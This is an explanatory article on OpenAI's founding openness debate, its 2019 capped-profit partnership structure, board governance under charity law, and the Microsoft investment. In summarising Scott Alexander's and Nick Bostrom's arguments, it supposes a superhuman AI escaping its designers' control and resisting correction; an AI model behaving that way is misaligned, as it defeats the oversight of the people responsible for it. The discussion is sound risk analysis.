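# OpenAI's 2019 Capped-Profit Restructuring and Microsoft Deal, and How They Changed the Complaints of Its AI-Risk Critics

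## OpenAI before 2019 and the objection that it was too open

OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In March 2019 it moved most of its staff into a new company, OpenAI LP, which capped investors' returns at an agreed multiple of their investment. In July OpenAI LP took $1 billion from Microsoft. Both steps drew comment from a loose group of researchers, bloggers and journalists whose main concern is that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. These AI-risk writers had been arguing about OpenAI since the week it opened, and some of them supported it. Their earliest complaint was that OpenAI meant to give too much away.

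### The founding promise

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, its research director, announced the laboratory in a short text on 11 December 2015 (OpenAI, 2015). Its co-chairs were Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX. They and other backers, including Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services, had committed $1 billion but expected the laboratory to spend very little of it in the first few years.

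Altman had proposed the idea to Musk in an email, which Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* reprints in its later appeal against OpenAI's reorganisation. He thought that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would therefore be better for someone other than Google to develop it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit.

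OpenAI firmly promised that, as a nonprofit, it would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and would build value for everyone rather than for shareholders. Its promise of openness, meaning the publication of research, code and models for anyone to use, was weaker than its later reputation suggests. OpenAI said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents it had, but the text did not oblige it to release everything.

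OpenAI's founding announcement also contained a safety qualification that has since disappeared. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the text that day for the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on catastrophic risks. In that copy, the founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review quoted the same wording a day later in *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). The copy on OpenAI's website now ends the sentence at "as possible". The formal mission statement also lost the word "safely", but much later. Gioino (2026) counted the statement's revisions in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, and Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, found no mention of safety in the 2024 version.

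### Alexander's objection

The best-known early reply came within a week, from the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), published on his blog Slate Star Codex, opens with a fable. A group of well-meaning people in the 1920s fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb, so they find a design that anyone can build from car parts and post the instructions to every household. However, a small mistake in assembly blows up the hemisphere.

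Alexander was criticizing statements from an interview that Altman and Musk gave to the journalist Steven Levy. In it, Altman went well beyond the written announcement, saying, "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone." Levy asked whether this would also arm a Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most people are good and that many AIs in many hands would restrain the occasional bad one, whereas nothing could restrain a single AI vastly stronger than all the others.

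Alexander thought this was the wrong villain. Both sides of the interview assumed that somebody would be able to control such a system well enough to use it, and he thought no one had a right to expect even that much control over the first superhuman AI. He instead imagined a race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control and will test his system for as long as necessary. Dr. Amoral does not worry about this and wants to finish first. Since testing takes time, Dr. Amoral wins if they start even. The hope had been that the most talented researchers would see the danger and join Dr. Good, giving him a head start that he could use for testing. Dr. Good loses that head start if he publishes his results before he trusts the system enough to build it, because Dr. Amoral can then build it immediately, and the most careless person with a computer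 sets the pace for the whole field.

Alexander's argument depends on two assumptions, which he stated openly. He expected, or at least could not rule out, a "hard takeoff", a jump from modest to vastly superhuman ability within weeks or months. His evidence was mostly evolutionary. Getting from cows to early hominids took some twenty million years, but getting from spears to nuclear weapons took only tens of thousands, so most of what matters in practice seems to lie within a narrow range of intelligence. He also assumed that AI would be hard to control. Software regularly does what its programmers wrote rather than what they meant, and although Google can patch a map program that sends drivers over a cliff, a system smarter than its makers might resist the patch. He granted that OpenAI's approach made good sense if progress turned out to be slow and control easy.

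He then asked what dangers openness was supposed to prevent, and found few as serious as extinction. A monopolist might dominate AI, but Microsoft had dominated desktop software and rivals had still overtaken it. Governments could break up or regulate a company that grew too strong. He was more worried about a company whose AI could overpower a state before the state noticed, but he argued that this would require a very fast takeoff, which is also when publication is most dangerous. He was almost casual about corporate control itself, writing, "So Google takes over the world? Fine." He added that he would have preferred constitutional government, but he did not consider corporate control a danger comparable to extinction. In 2015, then, before the later complaints about OpenAI's investors, a leading AI-risk writer treated corporate ownership of AI as a tolerable outcome.

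The essay's last part is less confident. Alexander noted that Musk, Altman and Thiel had read the same literature as he had and shared its worries, so perhaps they knew something he did not. People in the field had told him that competition was increasing and that several teams were rushing ahead with little caution. If they were right, he thought, OpenAI looked like an act of desperation, a careful team's gamble to get ahead. He hoped that its leaders had some process for deciding which results to hold back. He quoted their goal without the word "safely", either because the website had changed within the week or because he had trimmed the sentence, so his quotation lacked the one hint that they had thought about this.

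Others who shared his general worry disagreed with him. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, answered that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing resources, which counts against the scenario of a lone Dr. Amoral with a download. He thought people should oppose secret large-scale projects. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported disagreement within the AI safety community, where many feared leaving a few people to build such a system and choose its values.

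### Bostrom's analysis

Much of Alexander's argument came from *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016) lists him as director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, with a recommended grant of $1.5 million for a centre on AI policy. Bostrom's paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* circulated in 2016 and appeared in a journal in 2017. It reached a more mixed conclusion than Alexander's, largely because it considered the near and distant future separately.

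Bostrom thought openness was good in the short term. Software and ideas are non-rival goods, meaning one person's use leaves no less for others, so releasing them spreads existing techniques at almost no cost. Over a somewhat longer period, the effect is less clear. A firm that cannot keep an idea to itself has less reason to pay for finding it, so a rule forcing everyone to be open might slow research, but a single laboratory that publishes out of altruism probably speeds it up. Bostrom expected faster progress to do more good than harm over this period, even after counting autonomous weapons, surveillance and lost jobs.

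For the long term, he judged openness by different criteria, namely its effects on the control problem (getting an advanced system to do what its designers intend) and on what he called the political problem (getting whoever commands such a system to use it for the common good). Openness affects the control problem mainly by narrowing the gap between competitors. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ only in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the lead.

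A developer with a small lead has little time for safety work. Bostrom imagined a safety mechanism that takes six months to design and test once the rest of the system works. A developer a year ahead of its nearest rival could do that work and still arrive first, but one only two months ahead would have to choose between the work and its lead. The same choice arises when safety reduces performance, for instance if a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. And the more teams there are near the front, the likelier it is that one of them will go ahead without safeguards. If, hypothetically, each team independently has a 5 per cent chance of being that reckless, the chance that at least one is rises from about 14 per cent with three teams to 64 per cent with twenty. This version of the objection is stronger than Alexander's because it requires only a crowded field, not a takeoff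 within weeks or a malicious actor waiting to download the plans. Ben Hoffman applied the point to OpenAI directly in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017), arguing that its published results made it easier to create still more competitors.

Bostrom accepted that openness has benefits even in the long term. It makes a small group less likely to monopolise advanced AI, which Musk said he founded OpenAI to prevent. It lets outsiders examine a laboratory's work, and he suspected that this scrutiny helps safety more than capability, because engineers can fool themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. Competitors also have less reason to hurry if they expect to share in the benefits whoever wins. But he was unpersuaded that many AIs would keep each other in check, because systems built from the same published code may all contain the same flaw.

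Bostrom's conclusion depended on what a laboratory is open about. He thought sharing safety techniques was clearly good as long as little else leaked out with them, and he also welcomed openness about goals and governance. Sharing code and science was risky, but mostly in the final stages, because whatever a laboratory publishes decades earlier will have spread by then anyway. A project could therefore start open and close later, but Bostrom recognized that a policy of openness is worthless as a promise to share the result if its owner can reverse it.

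### How the objection lost its target

In an early email, public since March 2024 and quoted by Willison (2024), Sutskever conceded the core of Alexander's case: in a hard takeoff, if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous developer with enough hardware. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He took the "Open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science". For the time being, he still favoured sharing everything because it helped recruitment. Bostrom had also observed that good researchers prefer employers who let them publish. At least one founder therefore regarded the policy that alarmed the AI-risk writers as temporary, but they had no way of knowing this.

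The change became public with the Charter, a page of principles that OpenAI first posted in April 2018 (Willison, 2026). It committed OpenAI to artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI system that can do most tasks people can do. The Charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) focused on this ambition. In the passage that mattered more to the argument about openness, OpenAI, which still published most of its research, said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing in future, while sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. This is nearly the same as Bostrom's division between helpful and harmful openness.

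OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it feared a late race for AGI in which nobody had time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be the project having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In Bostrom's terms, this clause lengthens the leader's lead by removing a competitor, and the leader can spend the extra time on safety. Bostrom had recommended that developers pledge to collaborate.

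The Charter's commitment to give way to a safety-conscious rival had gaps. It did not specify who would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious or close enough to count, and it bound only OpenAI. A careless rival would not trigger it, so OpenAI remained free to race when racing was most dangerous. The Charter also promised that OpenAI would stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the ground that advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI would therefore need to be very good at recognising when to give way while it was still trying to lead the field.

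Even so, people inside OpenAI took the clause seriously. Dario Amodei, a senior researcher who later co-founded the rival company Anthropic, had pressed for it, according to Tech Brew's summary of an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation. Zvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes the magazine's account of a ranked list of safety demands that Amodei gave Altman around the Microsoft deal, with preserving the clause at the top. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, and Not For Private Gain lists the commitment among those that survived the 2025 reorganisation. Altman does not repeat the commitment in *Our principles* (2026), where he wrote only that he expected periods in which OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and other AGI projects before going further.

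OpenAI first conspicuously held back a model in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, which writes passages of text. It released only a smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. OpenAI was worried about misuse and the effect on society. Altman has since called the worry "misplaced", but credits it with leading OpenAI to its later practice of releasing systems step by step. The worry was closer to Levy's Dr. Evil than to anything Alexander or Bostrom feared, since nobody thought GPT-2 might escape control. Still, OpenAI was now withholding a model after AI-risk writers had attacked it for publishing everything, and it did so a month before it announced OpenAI LP.

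### The money runs short

By then, funding was also falling short of the $1 billion pledged in 2015, most of which never arrived. OpenAI (2024) said its nonprofit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors in total, roughly a seventh of the announced sum. It added that Musk had wanted to announce the larger figure. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) gives Musk's share as $38 million.

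Meanwhile, OpenAI's costs were rising. Training larger models takes more computing power, and OpenAI had to rent or build that capacity while competing with Google for staff. When it presented OpenAI LP in March 2019, it spoke of investing billions of dollars in the coming years in cloud computing, AI supercomputers and people. Bostrom had written in his paper that once algorithms are public, competitors differ mainly in computing power, which goes to whoever can pay for it. As a nonprofit that published its methods and relied on donations, OpenAI was short of computing power, which it could not get from other people's publications.

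By 2017 the founders saw the problem but disagreed about how to solve it. OpenAI says they and Musk agreed that year that the next phase would need a for-profit structure. According to a timeline OpenAI published during its lawsuit with Musk, he demanded majority ownership, absolute control and the role of CEO that autumn, then argued in January 2018 that OpenAI would certainly fail unless it merged with Tesla. This is one litigant's account, but other sources support some of it. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes emails from the case in which two co-founders objected that Musk would hold too much power, and Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says Musk Wanted Control of OpenAI* (2026) reports similar sworn testimony from Altman. Musk complained that Altman and his deputy had turned to making money behind his back. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury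 that rejected his suit in May 2026 found only that he had filed too late, and did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its founding mission.

Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI said at the time that he would continue to donate and advise, but Altman testified that Musk had already suspended his quarterly payments in 2017. Altman described an organisation run "on a shoestring" with very little cash in hand, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, live coverage of the 2026 trial. In 2018 OpenAI tried to raise $100 million and got just under $50 million. One of the larger donors was Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, which also funded a good deal of AI-risk research, so part of the movement that had objected to OpenAI's openness was helping to keep it solvent. OpenAI says that in December 2018 Musk told his former colleagues to raise billions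 a year immediately or forget it.

In its Charter, OpenAI already anticipated needing "substantial resources" and promised to minimise conflicts of interest that could compromise broad benefit. When Microsoft invested, Kahn (2019) compared the deal with the founding announcement, which had described OpenAI as free from the need for financial return, and remarked that this was a very different OpenAI. But OpenAI had started to become less open at least a year before the investment, as its AI-risk critics had wanted.

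## How the capped-profit company worked

Brockman and Sutskever announced OpenAI LP on 11 March 2019 in a post on OpenAI's website. About 100 people worked in the new company, on capabilities, safety and policy. The original charity continued as OpenAI Nonprofit, which governed the company, ran some educational programmes and hosted what OpenAI called policy initiatives. The machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan (2020) discussed the post the next day in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*. He could not work out what those initiatives were if the policy team had moved to the company.

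OpenAI argued that it needed the change to pay for computing power and staff, since a charity has no shares to sell to investors or to offer recruits whom Google would pay in stock. Sutskever wrote in a Reddit comment, which TechCrunch quoted on the day of the announcement, that without a massive increase in spending on computing power there was "no way of staying at the cutting edge of AI research". That October, after the Microsoft deal, Altman said OpenAI would probably need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised. Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, compared this with the charity United Way, which says it raises $4.6 billion every year.

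An ordinary company could have raised the money, but its directors have duties to shareholders, which Brockman said rule out some decisions. For example, a board that wanted to hand the company's work to a safer rival would have to explain to shareholders why it was giving away their property. OpenAI said it knew of no existing legal structure that struck the right balance, so it adapted the limited partnership.

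### General and limited partners

A limited partnership (LP) has two kinds of partner. The general partner runs the business and is liable for its debts. The limited partners contribute money or work and share in the profits, but they can lose no more than they put in and usually have little say in management. "Limited" refers to their liability, and TechCrunch told its readers that LP did not stand for "limited profit".

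In OpenAI LP, the investors and employees were the limited partners, and OpenAI Nonprofit acted as general partner through a subsidiary. The legal study *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) identifies that subsidiary as OpenAI GP LLC, whose only member was the nonprofit and which federal tax law treats as part of it.

This arrangement separated control from ownership. Aprill and colleagues could not determine how much of the partnership the nonprofit owned, but inferred from its 2021 tax return that the share was 50 per cent or less. A shareholder with less than half of an ordinary company can be outvoted, but OpenAI Nonprofit managed the partnership as general partner, whatever its share.

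### The cap and its arithmetic

An investor who put in $10 million at the first-round cap of 100 times the investment could receive at most $1 billion. If the stake earned $400 million, the investor would keep all of it. If it earned $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the other $4 billion would go to OpenAI Nonprofit. Khosla Ventures, one of the investors OpenAI named, put in $50 million, according to Sacra's *OpenAI governance by force*. At a cap of 100 times, it could have received up to $5 billion.

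STVP's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2024), a talk recorded at Stanford, compared this capped equity to a bond, because OpenAI owes its investors a finite amount and their claim ends once it is paid. The comparison is accurate about the cap but misleading about returns below it. A bondholder can sue for fixed payments due on fixed dates, but OpenAI's limited partners had no such right. Their paperwork opened with a large purple box warning that the partnership might never make a profit and that the general partner could put all its cash back into research. The operating agreement of a later subsidiary, in which Microsoft held its stake, advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". OpenAI's investors therefore took at least as much risk as ordinary shareholders and gave up any gain above the cap.

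How successful would OpenAI have to be before the cap took anything from them? If nobody else ever invested, the first investors' stake would grow exactly as fast as the company, and the cap would bind once the company was worth 100 times what it had been worth when they bought in. But growing companies raise money by selling new stakes, and each sale shrinks the percentage that earlier investors hold. This is called dilution. With it, the investor's multiple is

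(growth in the company's value) × (fraction of the original percentage that the investor still holds).

So an investor who still holds half of the original percentage reaches a cap of 100 only when the company has grown 200-fold.

The table below shows the calculation for the $10 million investor. It assumes that the company was worth $1 billion just after the investment, so that $10 million bought 1 per cent. The $1 billion valuation is invented, because OpenAI's announcement did not give one. The table also assumes that profits were divided in proportion to ownership, though the real agreements may have been more complicated.

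| Portion of the company sold in each of five later rounds | Investor's remaining stake | Company value at which a cap of 100 binds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00% | $100 billion |
| 10% | 0.59% | $169 billion |
| 20% | 0.33% | $305 billion |

OpenAI planned to raise billions, so the bottom rows are more realistic than the top one. Aprill and colleagues cite press reports from late 2023 that valued the partnership at $80 billion to $90 billion. At that value, even an undiluted investor in this example would have been below the cap, almost five years after the announcement and a year after ChatGPT appeared. If the cap had been ten times the investment, investors would have reached it at a tenth of the values in the table, between $10 billion and about $31 billion.

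A high valuation did not by itself pay anyone. The nonprofit would receive profits above the cap only when the company paid them out, and the general partner could postpone payouts indefinitely. As investors approached the cap, their stake would stop rising in value with the company, because a sensible buyer would pay no more for it than the payments remaining under the cap.

The 100x cap applied only to the first round. OpenAI said it negotiated the cap with each limited partner in advance and expected lower multiples in later rounds as the risk fell. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post whose author and several friends had misunderstood this, therefore describes OpenAI as a company that tends to negotiate profit caps rather than as a "capped-profit company". By 2021 Altman was saying that the cap had fallen to single digits, apparently for new investors. The most OpenAI could ever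 owe was the sum of every investment multiplied by its own cap, which outsiders could not calculate because they did not know the terms.

The cap was even harder to apply to employees. OpenAI said it capped their returns too, but a multiple of the money invested means little for someone who contributed work instead. The forum post could not establish how employee equity worked. In the Stanford talk, the interviewer asked what the founders' cap was a multiple of, since they had presumably not bought their shares. The speaker was not sure he understood the question.

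### Does a cap of 100 limit anyone?

Many readers thought the cap was too high to matter. TechCrunch reported complaints that the structure was limited "in name only" and suggested that a cap of 10 or 20 times the investment might have achieved many of the same goals. It also recalled OpenAI's founding promise of 2015 and asked how OpenAI would now differ from the large companies it had contrasted itself with. In Nonprofit Quarterly (2019), a magazine about the charity sector, Ruth McCambridge proposed the name "partial inurement" for the arrangement. Inurement is the legal term for a charity's earnings flowing to its insiders, which American tax law forbids. Irpan was calmer. He compared a return of 100 times to investing early in a very good start-up, though not one of the very few that do far better.

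Brockman replied to critics of the cap that if OpenAI built AGI, it would create orders of magnitude more value than any existing company, and the investors' capped returns would be a small fraction of the total. Investors and employees would receive roughly what a fairly successful start-up pays, he argued, and the nonprofit would hold legal title to the rest on the world's behalf.

The arithmetic supports him if one grants the premise. Suppose the first-round investors put in $100 million for a tenth of a company worth $1 billion, and ignore dilution. If the company grows to $50 billion, their tenth is worth $5 billion, which is below the $10 billion cap, so they can receive all of it. If it grows to $1 trillion, their tenth is worth $100 billion, but they can receive only $10 billion, or 1 per cent of the company's value. At $100 trillion they still receive $10 billion, or 0.01 per cent.

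Under the cap, the nonprofit would receive enormous sums if OpenAI built AGI, but probably nothing if OpenAI became an excellent software company without building AGI. Someone who thought AGI was a fantasy could reasonably see OpenAI LP as an ordinary start-up with an odd slogan. TechCrunch compared the offer to selling property on Mars. Irpan thought this was the real disagreement. In his view, the detractors understood OpenAI's argument but did not think OpenAI believed it.

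OpenAI's account of how it would make money did not help persuade them. The journalist Brian Merchant recounts a public interview from spring 2019 in which Altman said OpenAI had never made any revenue and had no plans to. He had made investors a "soft promise" that once OpenAI had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system to find a way to generate a return. In the March announcement, OpenAI likewise said it was concentrating on new technology rather than commercial products and hoped to leave the question of returns until it had created safe AGI.

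Some investors had the opposite complaint, that the cap was too strict. A venture capital fund typically makes most of its profit from one or two companies and loses money or breaks even on many of the others. A second TechCrunch article, reposted in Climateer Investing's *Elon Musk's OpenAI to Offer Securities* (2019), asked how a fund manager whose one great success was OpenAI could explain to clients that he had signed away "that next 150x". This is some evidence that the cap had a cost for investors who put any weight on Brockman's scenario, since they were giving up any returns above it.

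Even a strict cap governs only how the proceeds are shared, and does not make anyone more careful in earning them. An investor who has received 3 times their original investment, under a cap of 100 times, gains from faster growth just as a shareholder in any other company does. If OpenAI LP was to behave differently from its competitors while still building AGI, its legal duties and board members would have to be the reason.

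### The duty to the Charter

A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest or, for a charity, in the interest of its purpose. OpenAI stated that the partnership's primary fiduciary duty was to advance the aims of the Charter. All investors and employees signed agreements accepting that this duty came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Not For Private Gain (2025), a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, points out that OpenAI created this duty by contract. American company law would not have imposed it by default.

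The duty mattered most for the Charter's promise to give way to a safety-conscious rival. In the announcement, OpenAI said it was willing to merge with such an organisation to avoid a race, even if investors received less or nothing. An investor who sued over such a merger would have to explain why they had signed a document containing the purple box.

Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine later applied the same logic to a case where OpenAI succeeds completely. In his hypothetical, which Willison quotes, OpenAI builds a benign superintelligence, and its board pays the investors their capped return, says "bye" and goes back to serving humanity. The investors protest, but they have no legal recourse because they agreed to these terms.

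The signed contract protected the directors from investors who wanted more profit, but left the directors to decide which of the Charter's aims should give way when they conflicted. The Charter's promises to stay at the cutting edge and to avoid a careless race could conflict, so the board could say it was advancing the Charter whether it slowed down for safety or raised another billion dollars and sped up.

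### Who could vote, and who sat on the board

OpenAI described two rules to keep the board's judgement independent of investors' financial interests. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners might conflict with the nonprofit's mission, including decisions about payouts to investors and employees.

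The board had eight members in March 2019, and fewer than half could hold stakes, so the limit was three. If all three employees on the board held stakes, the five outsiders would decide any question involving a conflict of interest, and three votes would presumably be enough. Fewer than three directors may actually have held stakes. The speaker in the STVP talk said that Altman had no equity, although the other founders did.

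The employees were Brockman, who chaired the board, Sutskever and Altman. Four of the outsiders are certain:

- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora and formerly Facebook's chief technology officer.
- Reid Hoffman, a founder of LinkedIn and one of OpenAI's original backers.
- Holden Karnofsky, the founder of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funded much of the research on AI risk.
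- Tasha McCauley, who had joined by the end of 2018.

The fifth was almost certainly Sue Yoon, although the announcement on OpenAI's website now lists Shivon Zilis, who had been an adviser to OpenAI. According to a footnote, the list shows the board as of 11 March 2019, but TechCrunch and Nonprofit Quarterly both printed it that month with Yoon in that place. Loeber, in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, found Yoon in the charity's tax filing for 2019 and Zilis only in the filing for 2020. He wondered whether the announcement had been wrong, but the press reports make it more likely that somebody changed the text afterwards.

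Karnofsky had joined OpenAI's board in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. AI-risk writers who worried about the new company therefore had one of their movement's main funders among the outsiders who could vote on its conflicts of interest.

The voting rules had some obvious gaps. They applied only to financial stakes in the partnership, not to interests in competitors or family ties to them. Karnofsky resigned in 2021, by Loeber's account because his wife was helping to start Anthropic, but the announced rules did not require him to. Hoffman's charitable foundation was one of the first investors, and OpenAI did not say whether its investment counted as a stake of his. OpenAI also did not say who would decide whether a question involved a conflict. If the full board decided, directors with stakes would help determine whether they themselves could vote.

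### What charity law required

An American charity may own a business, alone or with private investors, but it must keep serving its charitable purpose. If it puts its assets into a partnership and the investors take control, those assets may serve the investors instead, and the charity can lose its tax exemption. Who controls the partnership is therefore an important legal question.

Aprill and colleagues describe two precedents, including *St. David's Health Care Systems* (2003), in which a nonprofit had contributed all its hospital assets to a partnership with a for-profit company. The federal appeals court wrote that if a nonprofit keeps control of such a partnership, courts will presume that the partnership's activities mainly serve the charitable purpose.

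A 2004 tax ruling shows that a charity can keep enough control of a joint business to stay tax-exempt without owning a majority of it. A university and a company that made interactive video training set up a business to train teachers. Each owned half of it and chose three of its six directors. But only the university could approve the curriculum, training materials, instructors and standards for completing a course, and their agreement required all contracts to be at fair market value. The tax authority concluded that the business contributed to the university's educational purpose, and the university kept its exemption.

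Aprill and colleagues found that OpenAI had gone further than either precedent required. For technical reasons, the 2004 ruling did not cover its subsidiaries, but the partnership agreement, as OpenAI described it in its tax return, followed the ruling's guidance. The partnership had to put charitable purposes ahead of profit, avoid anything that would endanger the exemption, and deal with the nonprofit at arm's length or on terms that favoured it. The nonprofit also controlled the general partner, which gave it authority over the entire business, whereas the university had kept authority only over educational decisions. The scholars describe this as wearing a belt and suspenders. Not For Private Gain similarly contrasts OpenAI Nonprofit's full management control with the powers of even a majority shareholder, who can generally do little more than elect directors and approve or block fundamental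 transactions.

If the nonprofit's board neglected the mission, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, had the clearest authority to act. That office can protect charitable assets and make directors perform their duties, although Aprill and colleagues call the state "remarkably hands-off". The attorney general of California might also protect assets held there, but questions about the board's composition belong to Delaware alone. Directors removed by the board might be able to sue their former colleagues, and in rare cases a Delaware court could authorise somebody else to bring a claim.

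The IRS provides only weak protection for a charity's original purpose. It checks that the charity serves some valid charitable purpose, but generally not whether that purpose is the one in its founding documents. A charity can change its purpose and report the change on its annual return.

Researchers, journalists and members of the public who feared that OpenAI was becoming reckless had no clear right to sue. They could complain to an attorney general, who might not act. Not For Private Gain adds that the attorneys general could reach the company only through the nonprofit, by supervising its directors. This oversight worked as long as those directors fully controlled the company. That dependence was one reason the group objected when OpenAI proposed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a change that OpenAI's *Our structure* dates to October 2025.

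An attorney general who took up the case would also have to show that OpenAI had departed from its purpose, which is vague. Aprill and colleagues quote the certificate of incorporation, which gives the purpose as providing for research, development and distribution of technology related to AI, which will benefit the public and which OpenAI will seek to open-source "when applicable". The quoted passage does not mention safety, which appears in the Charter and in the investors' paperwork. The scholars also note that there was no easily measurable test, such as a requirement that the company regularly pay some of its income to the nonprofit. A subsidiary that drifted gradually towards profit might never do anything a court could identify as a breach.

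### Formal authority and the ability to use it

On paper, the board of OpenAI Nonprofit had almost complete authority. It could dismiss the chief executive, refuse every payout and merge the company into a rival's project. In practice, its ability to do these things depended on people who had no vote.

The board could supervise the company only if it knew what was happening there. Three of its members were employees who ran the company, while the five outsiders had other jobs and would learn much of what they knew from those three. The charity-law scholars write that even the most carefully designed structure is "for naught" unless directors carry out their duties, and they trace the board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 to its growing difficulty in supervising him.

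The board's control also depended on the staff going along with its decisions. Brockman acknowledged in 2019 that the board made the high-level decisions but that employees did the work and had the keys to the technology. He relied on their belief in the mission, and said they regularly took him, Altman or Sutskever aside when they thought OpenAI was going wrong. Some had objected during the design of OpenAI LP. But the new structure gave employees equity, to attract and keep them. The more that equity was worth, the more a decision against the company's commercial interest would cost the people who had to carry it out. In 2019 this was a small problem, because the company had no revenue and the equity was unlikely to pay off. Aprill and colleagues thought it had become a large one by 2023, when almost all the staff threatened to leave unless Altman returned.

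The safeguards were not permanent. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that it might "update our implementation as the world changes", and that the mission came first even with respect to the company's structure. This clause made sense because nobody had built a company like this before, and a rule that turned out to harm the mission ought to be open to repair. But it would also let a future board weaken the rules on the ground that the mission required more money. The day after the announcement, Irpan included among the critics' questions what would stop the figure of 100 from becoming 1,000. Raising a cap takes money from the nonprofit and gives it to investors, so under the voting rules the decision should have fallen to directors without financial stakes. Preventing an increase was therefore probably up to five people or their successors.

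Those five would also have to consider how to raise the next round of money, because OpenAI LP intended to spend billions before it earned anything. Its limited partners could not outvote the board, but they and any prospective investor could refuse to fund the next supercomputer.

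## What Microsoft bought in July 2019

On 22 July 2019, four months after announcing OpenAI LP, OpenAI said that Microsoft was investing $1 billion. Altman had spent 30 days negotiating the contract, and the two sides signed it early that month, according to a New York Times report reprinted as The Sunday Guardian's *With $1 billion from Microsoft*. Bass (2019) pointed out in *Microsoft Invests $1 Billion in Partnership With Elon Musk’s OpenAI* that the sum was small for Microsoft, which had more than $100 billion in cash. It was roughly seven times what donors had given OpenAI's nonprofit. The money went to OpenAI LP, but OpenAI told Bass that Microsoft's partnership was with the whole organisation.

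The two companies had done business before, though OpenAI had also used Microsoft's rivals. GeekWire, a Seattle technology site, reconstructed their dealings from more than 200 documents in Musk's lawsuit, many of which became public in early 2026. In 2016 OpenAI was running its research on Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft persuaded it to switch with what Altman called a $50 million "compute donation" spread over three years. In 2017 OpenAI asked for far more computing, to train a system that could beat professionals at the video game Dota 2. A Microsoft executive told the chief executive, Satya Nadella, that the cost made the request a non-starter, so OpenAI bought the computing from Google instead. By January 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, was complaining that OpenAI treated his company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" (the chips used to train AI systems).

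### The announced terms

Each company published its own announcement, and they differed in places.

| Part of the deal | OpenAI (2019) | Microsoft (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $1 billion to support building AGI | $1 billion within a "multiyear partnership" |
| Cloud computing | Microsoft becomes OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider | OpenAI moves its services to Azure; the headline calls the computing partnership exclusive |
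| Supercomputers | The companies jointly develop new Azure supercomputing technologies | The same |
| Commercialisation | Microsoft becomes preferred partner for "pre-AGI technologies" that OpenAI decides to license | Microsoft becomes preferred partner for "new AI technologies" |

OpenAI would train and run its models on Azure, the business through which Microsoft rents out computers in its data centres. The two companies would design the machines together, and Microsoft promised they would be of "unprecedented scale". Microsoft also expected the improvements to Azure to help other developers build AI applications, so it would gain engineering experience it could sell to other customers.

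Brockman wrote in OpenAI's announcement that increasingly powerful systems required a lot of capital for computing. The obvious way to pay for it was to build a product, he wrote, but that "would mean changing our focus", so OpenAI would instead license some of its technology to a partner that would sell it. The plan was a change from that spring, when Altman had told an audience that OpenAI had no plans to make revenue.

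Neither company defined "preferred partner". The phrase is weaker than "exclusive", the word OpenAI used for the cloud contract, and it allowed other licensees. Microsoft's list of terms also omitted the most unusual condition, that its commercial role stopped at AGI.

### The AGI boundary

Under this condition, OpenAI could license to Microsoft anything it built short of AGI, but would keep any AGI for itself. Nadella confirmed the arrangement when he testified in May 2026. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported that under the initial agreements Microsoft would get no interest in OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI.

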